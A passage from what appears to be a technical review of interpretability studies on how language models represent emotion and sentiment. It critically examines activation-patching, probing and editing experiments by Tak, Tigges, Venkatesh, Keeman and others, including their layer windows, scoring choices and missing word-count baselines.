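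As a control, Tak and colleagues had the model name a text's first word ("I" for "I saw moldy food") and again patched 200 pairs with three-layer windows. Patches worked best around the final layers, and the band of effective layers was less distinct than for emotion.

This task is rather different from inferring emotion, though, because the model only has to copy a word from a fixed place, not sort a whole story into a category. A closer control would have the model sort the same stories by topic, such as work, family or health. If topic patches also succeeded around layer 10, those layers would be a general site for classifying text, not one specific to emotion.

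### Attention first, feed-forward second

To explain these results, Tak and colleagues propose that the attention sublayers of a few consecutive middle layers gather emotional information from the earlier tokens and add it to the residual stream at the last token, and that the feed-forward sublayers that follow process it.

The evidence for the first half is fairly good. Attention patches work in these layers and fail elsewhere, deleting layer 10's attention output harms the answer more than deleting its feed-forward output, and the last token needs little from the story after these layers. The paper's maps of which words the last token attends to are also consistent with it.

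The second half is weaker, because a patched activation also carries the results of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back the right answer, even though the circuit normally needs the head too, because the saved activation came from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

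A feed-forward patch at layer 11 has the same ambiguity. In the source run, the sublayer's input already contained what the attention sublayers had collected about the dog. Its output might transfer "sadness" because the sublayer computed the emotion or because it amplified one already present. The ablations indicate that the model needs these feed-forward outputs to some degree, but they don't show what the outputs contribute. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest path patching, which limits a patch's effect to one chosen later component. This could show whether the attention output influences the answer directly or mainly through the feed-forward sublayers.

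### How narrow the band really is

The range "layers 9 to 11" is less precise than it sounds because it depends on the size of the windows. If layer 10 alone carried the emotion, a three-layer window would succeed whenever it included layer 10. Those windows are centred on layers 9, 10 and 11, so a single important layer would look like a band of three.

The way Tak and colleagues count successes has a similar effect. A patch succeeds only if it changes the top label to the source story's emotion. Suppose that "joy" leads "sadness" by 4 logits, and that attention patches at layers 9, 10 and 11 shift the difference towards "sadness" by 3, 5 and 3 logits. Patched one at a time, only layer 10 changes the label, even though layers 9 and 11 together produce a larger shift. If the effects add up, three-layer windows succeed only when centred on layers 9, 10 or 11, which would also be the result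 if layers 9 and 11 contributed nothing.

Tak and colleagues ran a test that helps to decide between the two cases, patching attention in Llama 3.2 1B with windows of one, three and five layers. Success was highest at layer 10 each time, and it rose with window size. If only layer 10 mattered, adding its neighbours should have made no difference.

The increase has a second possible explanation. In a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Zhang and Nanda compared patching several feed-forward layers together with patching them one by one and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum. They suggest that a group of layers may perform a computation that no single layer can, or that a joint patch keeps the second text's information from flowing back in between the patched layers. In the dog example, a wide window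 brings in more information about the dog and blocks information about the child. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise researchers to patch single layers first and to use windows only when the individual effects are small.

Tak and colleagues note that the transfer was harder in larger models and needed a wider window of layers, and they used five layers in every model to keep the comparison consistent. Five layers are 31% of the depth of Llama 3.2 1B but only 12% of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. The bands therefore locate the effect more precisely, relative to depth, in the larger models, but the evidence is still for the joint effect of five layers.

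A continuous score would make the contributions of single layers visible. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which for the dog and child stories is the logit of "sadness" minus the logit of "joy". Researchers often rescale it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{child}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{dog}} - \text{LD}_{\text{child}}}$$

$\text{LD}$ is the logit difference in the run that the subscript names. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it makes the logit difference as large as in the dog story's own run. In the invented example above, layers 9 and 11 would score between 0 and 1. The score also rises when a patch lowers the logit for "joy" without raising the one for "sadness", so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual answers too. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, used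 such a score when patching single attention heads between matched sentences.

Another problem is that the stories about the dog and the child differ in topic, wording and grammar as well as in emotion, and a patch transfers whatever differs at that point in the network. Since the researchers looked only at the emotion label, they wouldn't have noticed if the patch had also turned a birth into a death. Large differences may also distort the measurement. According to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

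### Finding a location and changing the model there

Research on factual knowledge gives reasons to doubt that finding where a model infers emotion would show engineers where to correct those inferences.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence and restored feed-forward activations in five-layer windows until the right answer returned. They then changed each fact with ROME, a method that rewrites the feed-forward weights of one layer. For instance, an edit might make the model say that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

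Hase and colleagues tested whether facts are easiest to change where they are stored. They found that edits worked no better at the layers the restoration test had picked out. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between edit success and the restoration effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this to only 94.8%. They also designed four other editing tasks to resemble the restoration test more closely. Even in the most similar one, adding the restoration results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

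Hase and colleagues argue that localization shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output, so they do not conclude that their localization results were wrong. One layer may be able to override what several others have contributed. For emotion, this means layers 9 to 11 may carry the information about the dog and still be a poor place to retrain the model. A successful intervention in these layers would also add little evidence that emotion inference happens there.

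Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this second point more forcefully. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, as the apparent site of truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads improved the truthfulness of the model's answers far more than editing random heads did. But when they optimised the edits, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five heads had scored highly on the probe.

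Patching is less vulnerable to this criticism than editing, because a patched vector comes from the model's own run on another story and isn't optimised to produce "sadness". The failure of attention patches in early and late layers also weakens the criticism somewhat, since Wang and Veitch's optimised edits worked in many places. But this failure shows only that the model's ordinary activations in those layers don't transfer the emotion. An optimised vector there might well do so.

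*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. Hochman and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions such as what Angela Merkel's mother tongue is, and searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". These sets often skipped layers, and most facts had at least one alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the network. The researchers suggest that an edit works because it interrupts a necessary step, which need not be where the fact is stored.

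Emotion inference may not work like factual recall. But if the model can also infer emotion by more than one route, patching would find the route it normally uses for a given prompt, and ablation would understate that route's importance because another could partly replace it. Neither method would then find all the layers that can infer an emotion.

### Understanding the story or assembling the answer

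Tak and colleagues patched and ablated activations only for stories that the model had labelled correctly. Their models' accuracy was about 40% or somewhat higher, so this excluded more than half of the stories for the weaker models.

Unlike training a probe, patching does not require correct labels. If a model wrongly answers "joy" for a sad story, a researcher can still test whether "joy" transfers to another run. If patches of wrong answers succeeded in the same layers as patches of right ones, that would mean the middle layers carry whatever answer the model is about to give, and that its mistakes arise there or earlier. If they succeeded in different layers, studying only correct answers would have hidden part of the process.

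Even when the model answers correctly, the patches don't show whether the middle layers work out the emotion or receive it already worked out. Attention at layer 10 might deliver a conclusion that the model had already reached at the word "died", or it might deliver "dog" and "died" separately for the feed-forward sublayers to combine into "sadness". An attention patch would succeed in both cases. In the first, the middle layers would only assemble an answer for this kind of prompt, while in the second they would be where the model understands the story. Copying a word like "sad" from the text can't be the whole explanation, because *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that patches also transfer emotions between stories without such words.

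Patching at the words of the story could separate the two processes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a simpler task, in which models including OLMo-2-13B read "the linguist will see the student" and had to complete "the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". Patching the subject of the first sentence changed the answer in early layers, but in late layers only patching the final token did. Testing only the final token would have missed the earlier stage.

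If emotion inference follows a similar course, patching at "died" should change the answer well before layer 10. The layer at which these patches stop changing the answer would show when the information has moved to later words, and probes at "died" could test whether the information that moves represents the event or an emotion. This is difficult with crowd-enVENT because its writers described their experiences freely, so their stories don't align word for word. The experiment requires pairs of sentences that are identical except for the words that make the news good or bad.

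## Good news and bad news in matched sentences

"This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible" form a matched pair. They share their topic, grammar and length, so if patching from one to the other changes the model's answer, the topic can't be the reason. Matched pairs usually test valence, which is simpler than distinguishing the thirteen emotions in the other experiments. A model can tell good news from bad without being able to tell fear from guilt.

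### One direction for sentiment

The approach goes back to Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with either two positive words or two negative ones. They then looked for a direction in the residual stream at the adjective that separated the positive reviews from the negative ones. Five methods, ranging from taking the difference between the two groups' average activations to optimising a direction for its effect on the answer, gave similar directions in GPT-2 small. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

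An ordinary patch replaces a whole vector. Tigges and colleagues also replaced only the part that lies along the sentiment direction. If $\mathbf{u}$ is that direction, with length 1, $\mathbf{h}$ the original vector and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ the one saved from the opposite review, the patched vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \big((\hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{u}\big)\,\mathbf{u}$$

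The patch leaves everything at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ unchanged. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, patching along the optimised direction reversed the answer on every template sentence. On real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it reversed 53.5% of the answers, while the four directions found by simpler methods reversed only 12% to 17%. One direction therefore explains the template sentences almost completely and natural text much less well. Part of the optimised direction's lead may come from overfitting, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

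The direction also responds to context. In "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts negative in GPT-2 small and turns positive within a few layers. The sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of 27 sentences with negations, depending on the method. Directions learned from the templates also transferred best to real reviews near the middle of the network, which suggests that they reflect more than the meanings of single words.

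### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues then asked where in the sentence the model stores this information. They had Pythia-2.8b classify reviews that contained at least one comma, and kept only those it got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, which is the 76% reported in the paper's abstract. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the loss from removing it everywhere. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

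A comma has no sentiment of its own, so attention heads must have copied sentiment to it from earlier words. The researchers call this the summarization motif. When they replaced each comma's entire vector with an average vector, accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than when they removed only the one direction. Most of the information the model uses from the commas for this task therefore seems to lie along that direction.

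A second experiment compared the commas with the words before them. In a short story, one person loves parties and another hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. The researchers fixed the attention patterns, so that the heads kept attending to the same words, and patched in the opposite preference. Patching the whole phrase reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas by 37%. In versions with full stops, the punctuation mattered more as the researchers added irrelevant text after each preference. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, rising to 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

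If the dog story works the same way, information about "died" may pass through a full stop before it reaches "Answer:", and patches at the last few tokens would miss that stage. But Tak and colleagues saw no clear peak at the end of the story, so emotion categories may take a different route. The reviews and party stories are also easier than most crowd-enVENT texts because they contain words like "hates" and "horrible".

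Later work supports the valence direction but makes it look less exact. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) found that sentiment vectors carry over well between datasets, but that sentiment follows a straight line only approximately. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from six Gemma 2 models by averaging activations over stories about each emotion. The vectors varied most along a direction that correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.78. That direction accounted for only 27% to 32% of the variation among the vectors, so most of the differences between emotions lie along other directions.

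### Accepted, rejected, received an email

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used reports of events rather than opinions like those in the film reviews, and concluded that models process bad news in earlier layers than good news. In one set of three matched sentences, the good news is "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today." The bad news replaces "accepted into" with "rejected from". The neutral baseline begins "I just received an email" and mentions the programme without giving an outcome.

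Venkatesh wrote 100 pairs of good and neutral news and 100 pairs of bad and neutral news about academia, careers and personal life, and tested Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The score compares the logits of two lists of possible first words for a reply:

$$s = \mathrm{logit}(\text{positive list}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{negative list})$$

Each term combines the logits of one list into a single number. The positive list contains "congratulations", "happy", "glad", "wonderful", "amazing", "thrilled", "proud", "fantastic" and "excellent". The negative list contains "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Venkatesh patched from the good or bad sentence into the neutral one and measured the change in score for each layer $l$ and position $t$:

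$$\Delta_{l,t} = s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{neutral}}$$

The effect peaked at 53% to 66% of the network's depth for good news and at 14% to 27% for bad news. The difference was significant in all three models for academic and personal news, but for career news it was clear only in the smaller Qwen model.

Five of the six words on the negative list are neutral, so a low score can mean that the model is about to sympathise or just answer "Noted". The score is best read as a measure of how inclined the model is to congratulate someone. It also reflects the tone of the model's own reply, whereas Tak and colleagues asked which emotion the writer had felt.

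Venkatesh repeated the scoring with two other pairs of lists, whose negative halves contain more negative words, such as "sadly" and "disappointing" in one and "failed" and "denied" in the other. The average score always kept its sign, and the sentences ranked fairly similarly across lists (correlations of 0.47 to 0.87). This check covers only the sentence scores, so the depth of the peaks could still depend on the list.

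### What the sign reversal rules out

Good and bad news about the same PhD programme should move the score in opposite directions. Venkatesh found this reversal in 69%, 80% and 85% of the pairs in the three models, and concluded that the models were not simply detecting the topic.

The conclusion is reasonable, since a pure topic detector would treat an acceptance and a rejection alike. But a detector for single words would also pass the test, because "accepted" and "rejected" are different words. Venkatesh's earlier blog post about a pilot study, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, claims that the test also rules out keyword detection, which doesn't follow.

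It is also unclear how much patching contributed to the pilot's reversal rates. With 50 pairs per condition, the Llama model's score had the expected sign for 46 good-news and 39 bad-news sentences. If the errors are independent, both signs should be right in about 72% of the pairs, close to the reported reversal rate of 70%. The Qwen model got 45 and 47 right, for which the same calculation gives 85%, and its reported rate was 84%. The models' ordinary reactions to the two sentences are therefore enough to produce rates like these. The rates confirm that the models distinguish good news from bad, but provide little evidence of where this happens.

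In some sets, the sentences also differ in more than the outcome. In one, the good news is finishing the region's hardest hiking trail and the neutral sentence is about a long hike, but the bad news is regaining lost weight. A patch from the bad-news sentence could transfer its topic as well as its valence. In another set, the supposedly neutral sentence is "My contract renewal came through this week", which most people would be glad to report.

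### Does bad news really peak first?

The answer depends on how the peak is defined. A patch from good news should raise the score and one from bad news should lower it, so the peak should be the largest value of $\Delta$ for good news and the most negative value for bad news. If a researcher takes the largest signed value in both cases, the bad-news "peak" falls where the patch lowers the score least. The following invented numbers describe a 16-layer model that treats both kinds of news identically.

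| Patched layer (depth) | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.19) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (0.38) | +1 | −1 |
| 10 (0.63) | +4 | −4 |
| 14 (0.88) | +3 | −3 |

Both effects are largest in absolute size at layer 10. The signed value peaks at layer 10 for good news and at layer 3 for bad news, where the patch has no effect. Both depths fall within the ranges Venkatesh reports.

It is unclear whether the published depths are based on signed effects or on their absolute sizes. The pilot post describes an important layer as one where a patch shifts the output towards a positive response, which is a signed criterion. The paper's heatmaps also show positive effects as bright and small or negative ones as dark. However, sentences with a larger maximum effect tended to have more negative scores (correlations of −0.49 to −0.68). Absolute sizes would be expected to produce this pattern,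 because worse news should cause a bigger change.

Even with absolute sizes, an early peak would need explaining. The heatmaps cover every layer and token position separately. At the last token, patching the final residual stream transfers the finished answer, so it must reproduce the bad-news score. For an earlier layer to peak, patching there would have to lower the score even further than the bad news does. If the experiment left out the last token, late layers had less chance to show an effect, because much of the information may already have moved to the last token.

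The effects tended to concentrate around the outcome phrase. Patching in the vector for "rejected" at an early layer is almost the same as inserting the word, while a patch at the end of the prompt transfers what the model has computed from the sentence. If the strongest patch is usually at the outcome word for bad news and at the end for good news, the two will peak at different layers even though the model processes both in the same order. A fair comparison would have to use the same position for both.

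That is difficult with these sentences because their words don't line up. In the PhD set, "rejected" is in the same position as "an" in the neutral sentence. In the contract set, the good, bad and neutral sentences have 9, 12 and 7 words, and in the biopsy set they have 7, 11 and 8. If the software matches positions from the left, the last word of the neutral sentence receives a vector from the middle of the bad news. Patching directly between "I just got accepted" and "I just got rejected", in both directions, would avoid most of these problems. Rescaling the effects, as researchers often do with the logit difference, would put good and bad news on a common scale.

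Venkatesh also steered the models on 50 neutral prompts. Adding the good-news direction at the layers where good news had peaked raised the score for 92% to 100% of the prompts. Adding the bad-news direction at the early layers strongly lowered the score in the Llama model, as expected, but the effect was weak and flat in both Qwen models. It is therefore not clear that the early layers of the Qwen models are a good place to control negative valence.

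Venkatesh suggests that the gap in depth may come from a bias towards negative information like the one in people, or that words like "rejected" and "denied" may be easier to recognise. Venkatesh also suggests that good and bad news are not two ends of one axis. Tigges and colleagues had already pointed out that this distinction is hard to define. If one direction marks emotionally charged words in general and another runs from negative to positive, their sum is a "positive" direction and their difference a "negative" one. The same activations can then be described with either a single valence axis or two separate directions.

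### Other evidence on the order

*Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, a blog study of Qwen3-8B by Camporese, found a different asymmetry. Camporese added or subtracted a valence direction at different layers while the model continued ambiguous sentences, then rated the results with a sentiment classifier. Positive steering worked best at layers 12 to 16 of 36 and backfired from about layer 24. Negative steering worked over a wider range, from about layer 8 to layer 20. The layer comparison used four prompts, and Camporese calls it a pilot.

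Hollowell's results suggest the opposite order, if anything. For each layer, Hollowell converted the emotion vectors into scores for all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary and checked how highly each vector ranked its own word, such as "happy" for the happiness vector. Positive words became readable no later than negative ones in all six models, though the negative words were more readable by the end. The test has little ability to detect an order in the four smaller models, where the typical emotion word is readable from the first layer. It also concerns the names of emotions, so it doesn't directly replicate the patching experiment. But if models generally processed negative content first, the test should have shown some sign of it.

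### Valence and category at different depths

The good-news peaks, at 53% to 66% of the depth, are close to layers 9 to 11 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, where Tak and colleagues could transfer emotion categories. The bad-news peaks are much earlier, even though seven of Tak and colleagues' thirteen labels are clearly unpleasant emotions. The results can both be right, because Tak and colleagues patched the end of the prompt, where early patches had little effect on any emotion. An early effect at a word like "rejected" would not have shown up there.

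Valence should settle before emotion category, for two reasons. The word "rejected" is nearly enough to establish that the news is bad, but whether the applicant feels sad, angry or ashamed depends on who was to blame and how much the place mattered, so the model has to combine several parts of the story. Valence is also easier to probe for, since the probe needs to draw only one boundary.

The probing results only partly fit this. Camporese's valence probe levelled off at about layer 12 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, a depth of 0.33, while Zhang and Zhong's probe for seven emotion classes levelled off at a depth of 0.75 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Radwan found the best valence direction near the end of Qwen3-8B, the same model Camporese used. Their disagreement may come from their methods, since Camporese trained the probe on valence labels and Radwan used none.

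In Hollowell's measurements of Gemma 2 27B, the vectors of the separate tokens, averaged over the stories before any layer has run, already order the emotions partly by pleasantness (a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings). The word statistics of the stories also distinguish individual emotions at this stage, since a linear map fitted between the token vectors of two models could match emotions it had never seen to their counterparts. The model's output vocabulary can name the emotions only from about halfway through, when the typical emotion's own word first enters the top 10,000 tokens at layer 23 of 46.

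## Stories that contain no emotion words

Word statistics alone can separate some emotions, so a probe on a middle layer may succeed partly by detecting single words. Suppose it labels "I was devastated when my father sold the house" as sadness. The model may have inferred what the sale meant to the writer, or it may only have copied a trace of "devastated" to the end of the prompt. The probe's score would be the same either way. Patching doesn't resolve this, because a patch that changes "joy" to "sadness" could transfer either an inference or a trace of the word.

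Michael Keeman, a clinical psychologist, raised this objection in *Whether, Not Which*, a preprint from March 2026, and wrote stories without emotion words to test it. He concluded that language models can detect that a situation is emotional without such words, but are somewhat worse at identifying the particular emotion.

### Did earlier studies depend on emotion words?

Keeman overstates when he claims that every earlier study of emotion inside language models used texts with explicit emotion words, and he counts crowd-enVENT among those texts. The story about the housemate with the knife and the one about the strawberry cobbler both come from crowd-enVENT, and neither names an emotion. The two stories in Tak and colleagues' prompt, about the dead dog and the newborn child, don't name one either, though the answers that follow them do.

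Other texts in the collection contain emotion words, which is why Troiano and colleagues masked those words for their readers. Tak and colleagues don't report separate results for stories with and without emotion words, so we don't know how much the stories with them contributed to the probe and patching results. Keeman's objection is therefore fair for part of their data.

A month later, Keeman's follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), repeated the claim and extended it to the stories Sofroniew and colleagues used to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. The claim seems to be wrong about those stories. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) quotes the instructions for them, which barred the model that wrote them from using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The scenarios in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) also avoid emotion words.

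### The vignettes and the comparison texts

For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman wrote 96 short third-person vignettes about eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes on each of three topics. For grief, the topics are bereavement, the end of a career and the end of a relationship. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table laid for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a man's photo and a small urn across from a woman's seat. Another 96 texts cover the same topics, but nothing emotional happens in them.

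For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts from crowd-enVENT, ten per emotion, all with explicit emotion words. Because he selected them for those words, they are more explicit than the collection as a whole. It is unclear how he chose the vigilance texts, since crowd-enVENT has no such label.

He used Tak and colleagues' prompt format and read the activations at the colon after "Answer". The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.2 1B, the only model in which he checked this, the worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference to the probes.

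### Noticing and naming

Keeman trained two kinds of linear probe on the vignettes. One separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts, and its AUROC was 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models. The other was an eight-way probe that distinguished the eight emotions. He also trained an eight-way probe on the texts with emotion words, and tested each eight-way probe on the texts used to train the other.

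| Model | Emotional or neutral: ceiling at layer (depth) | Eight-way AUROC, texts with emotion words | Eight-way AUROC, vignettes | Trained on texts with emotion words, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on texts with emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B instruct | 4 (0.25) | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base | 6 (0.38) | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
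| Llama 3 8B instruct | 3 (0.09) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 4 (0.13) | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | 4 (0.10) | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | 5 (0.12) | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly within the first 9% to 38% of the network. Eight-way AUROC was 1.1 to 6.6 points lower on the vignettes than on the texts with emotion words, and the gap was smallest in the larger models. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5. Keeman compares these scores with 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy, so they are closer to chance than he suggests, though still well above it.

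From this he infers two mechanisms. "Affect reception" detects in the early layers that something emotionally significant has happened, whatever the wording. "Emotion categorization" then identifies which emotion it is, and emotion words provide a shortcut. He compares this to accounts of the brain in which a fast reaction to significance precedes recognition of the emotion, but he means it only as an analogy. Affect reception also differs from judging valence, because vignettes about ecstasy and grief both count as emotional.

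The order of the two steps is plausible, but the probes don't show that they are separate mechanisms. An eight-way choice is harder than a yes-or-no choice, so a single process that gradually refines the model's representation of the story would also let the yes-or-no probe succeed first. That probe was also already at its ceiling without emotion words, so it couldn't have shown a benefit from them.

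An experiment that damages one ability and spares the other would provide better evidence. For instance, a researcher could remove the direction that separates emotional from neutral text and test whether the model can still tell grief from rage. If it could, the naming step wouldn't depend on that direction.

### Would counting words have worked as well?

A story can avoid the word "grief" and still contain "urn", "funeral" and "widow", so a model might identify the emotion from related words alone. The early ceiling in Keeman's results fits this possibility too, because attention begins to copy information about the words to the end of the prompt in the first few layers. A word-count classifier trained on the same vignettes, like the baseline Bollepally and colleagues used, would test for it.

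In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman checked each vignette against word lists rather than using such a classifier. The lists had about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions and about 35 each for positive and negative feeling. Most vignettes contained no listed emotion word and at most one word from the positive and negative lists. This shows that he followed his own rule in writing them, but a trained classifier could also learn from words that aren't on the lists.

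Keeman ruled out one simple explanation, that the probe was only detecting vivid writing. He wrote 24 detailed descriptions of things like printing presses, tidal flats and morning markets, with no human stakes, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B. The probe's average probability that a text was emotional was 0.04 for these descriptions and 0.999 for the emotional vignettes, and it classified none of the descriptions as emotional. But a probe that only detected words like "urn" would also have classified a description of a printing press as neutral.

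He describes the probe on layer 0, the token embeddings, as effectively a word-count classifier, and reports that the vivid descriptions averaged 0.32 on it, with some above 0.5. This can't be right as stated, because the final colon has the same embedding in every text. If he means the output of the first layer, the vignettes' scores there would be the closest substitute for the missing baseline, but he gives scores only for the vivid descriptions.

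The follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect*, is a collection of 480 texts for further tests, including 192 emotional vignettes and a matched neutral version of each. The original 96 vignettes are among the 192. In one emotional vignette, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the father updates a spreadsheet.

VADER, a sentiment tool that adds up positive and negative scores for individual words, rated the emotional vignettes as more negative than the neutral ones. The published test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. Keeman also tried a transformer classifier fine-tuned on Reddit comments, and the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.73. A word list with no training on these texts was therefore almost as good at detecting whether a vignette was emotional as a network that reads words in context.

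Keeman replies that none of the strongly positive or negative words VADER recognised names an emotion. Words such as "died", "death", "wrong" and "approved" describe the situation instead. VADER's median score also had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions, so it wasn't separating good feelings from bad. This is a good answer to the charge that the stories contained emotion words, but it doesn't answer the broader objection, because a probe can detect "died" without the model having understood what happened to whom.

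Naming the emotion was much harder for these tools. A lexicon that links about 14,000 words to eight emotions barely distinguished the vignettes' categories, and the transformer classifier chose the right emotion for only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Guessing among the classifier's seven classes would give 14.3%, so its errors must have been systematic. Keeman reports that it tended towards disgust, and the average probability it gave that a vignette was emotional was 0.44. Unlike the probes, it had not been trained on vignettes like these, so its failure is little evidence of how well a word-count classifier trained like the probes could do.

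### What averaged word vectors can do

Barenholtz comes closest to supplying the missing baseline, with a different set of stories. He used static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. He then represented each story by the average of its words' vectors. Averaging discards word order, and no network processes the story.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the 709 stories, which covered twelve emotions, under the same ban on emotion words that Sofroniew and colleagues used. Barenholtz computed a direction for each emotion by taking the average vector of its stories minus the average of the other stories, after removing variation that also occurs in neutral dialogues. He then tested these directions on stories about new topics. They separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the word vectors,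 and picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Even directions made only from the emotions' names reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

He explains this with one of the original stories about desperation, in which a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate" but contains many words that often appear near it. The same holds for text written by people. In GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about one point.

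A story without emotion words can still reveal the emotion through its vocabulary. Keeman's probes scored higher, at 0.93 to 0.99, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because Barenholtz tested on new topics, while Keeman apparently divided the vignettes at random within each emotion. If so, a test vignette about bereavement would usually have other bereavement vignettes by the same author in the training set. Testing the static vectors on Keeman's vignettes, with whole topics held out, would be an easy way to settle how much the network adds.

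In Barenholtz's other comparisons, which concern places, dates and pain, language models often did better than the static vectors, and he doesn't conclude that the models have only word associations. He also points out that averaged vectors can't handle scenarios in which one quantity changes but the wording barely does, and he expects such scenarios to be better evidence about the model itself.

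### Other differences between the two sets

The drop in eight-way AUROC may not come from the missing emotion words either. The emotional vignettes average 116 words, several times the length of a typical crowd-enVENT text. They are also written in the third person by one author, whereas the crowd-enVENT texts are mostly first-person accounts by many people. Any of these differences could make the emotion harder to read at the end of the prompt.

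Maheswaran and Desarkar's comparison of crowd-enVENT with and without masked emotion words is better controlled, because the stories stay the same. Masking lowered the probe's accuracy only moderately. Together, the two studies suggest that emotion words help but aren't necessary. Keeman could test this more directly by adding a sentence such as "She was grieving" to each of his vignettes.

The transfer results have a similar problem. In every model, probes trained on the vignettes and tested on the texts with emotion words did better than probes trained and tested in the opposite direction. Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes produce a purer emotion signal. But the texts with emotion words are easier to classify, so a transferred probe should also score higher on them. Compared with a probe trained on the same kind of text it is tested on, a transferred probe loses 0.046 to 0.124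 on the vignettes and 0.039 to 0.075 on the texts with emotion words. In Llama 3 8B base, the vignette-trained probe loses almost as much (0.053) as the other one (0.061).

Keeman also tested whether the activations group stories by emotion or by topic, for example whether grief vignettes about bereavement resemble grief vignettes about a ruined career more than rage vignettes. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, was significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest, in Llama 3 8B instruct and Gemma 2 9B base. He attributes the result to low statistical power, estimated at 20% to 40%, and calculates that he would need about three times as many vignettes. The new collection has twice as many emotional vignettes as the old one (Keeman calls the increase fourfold), but only four for each combination of emotion and topic.

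In four of the six models, the activations also grouped the stories more by which set they came from than by emotion. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which grouped them more by emotion. The stories' format therefore strongly influences the activations even where a probe can identify the emotion almost perfectly.

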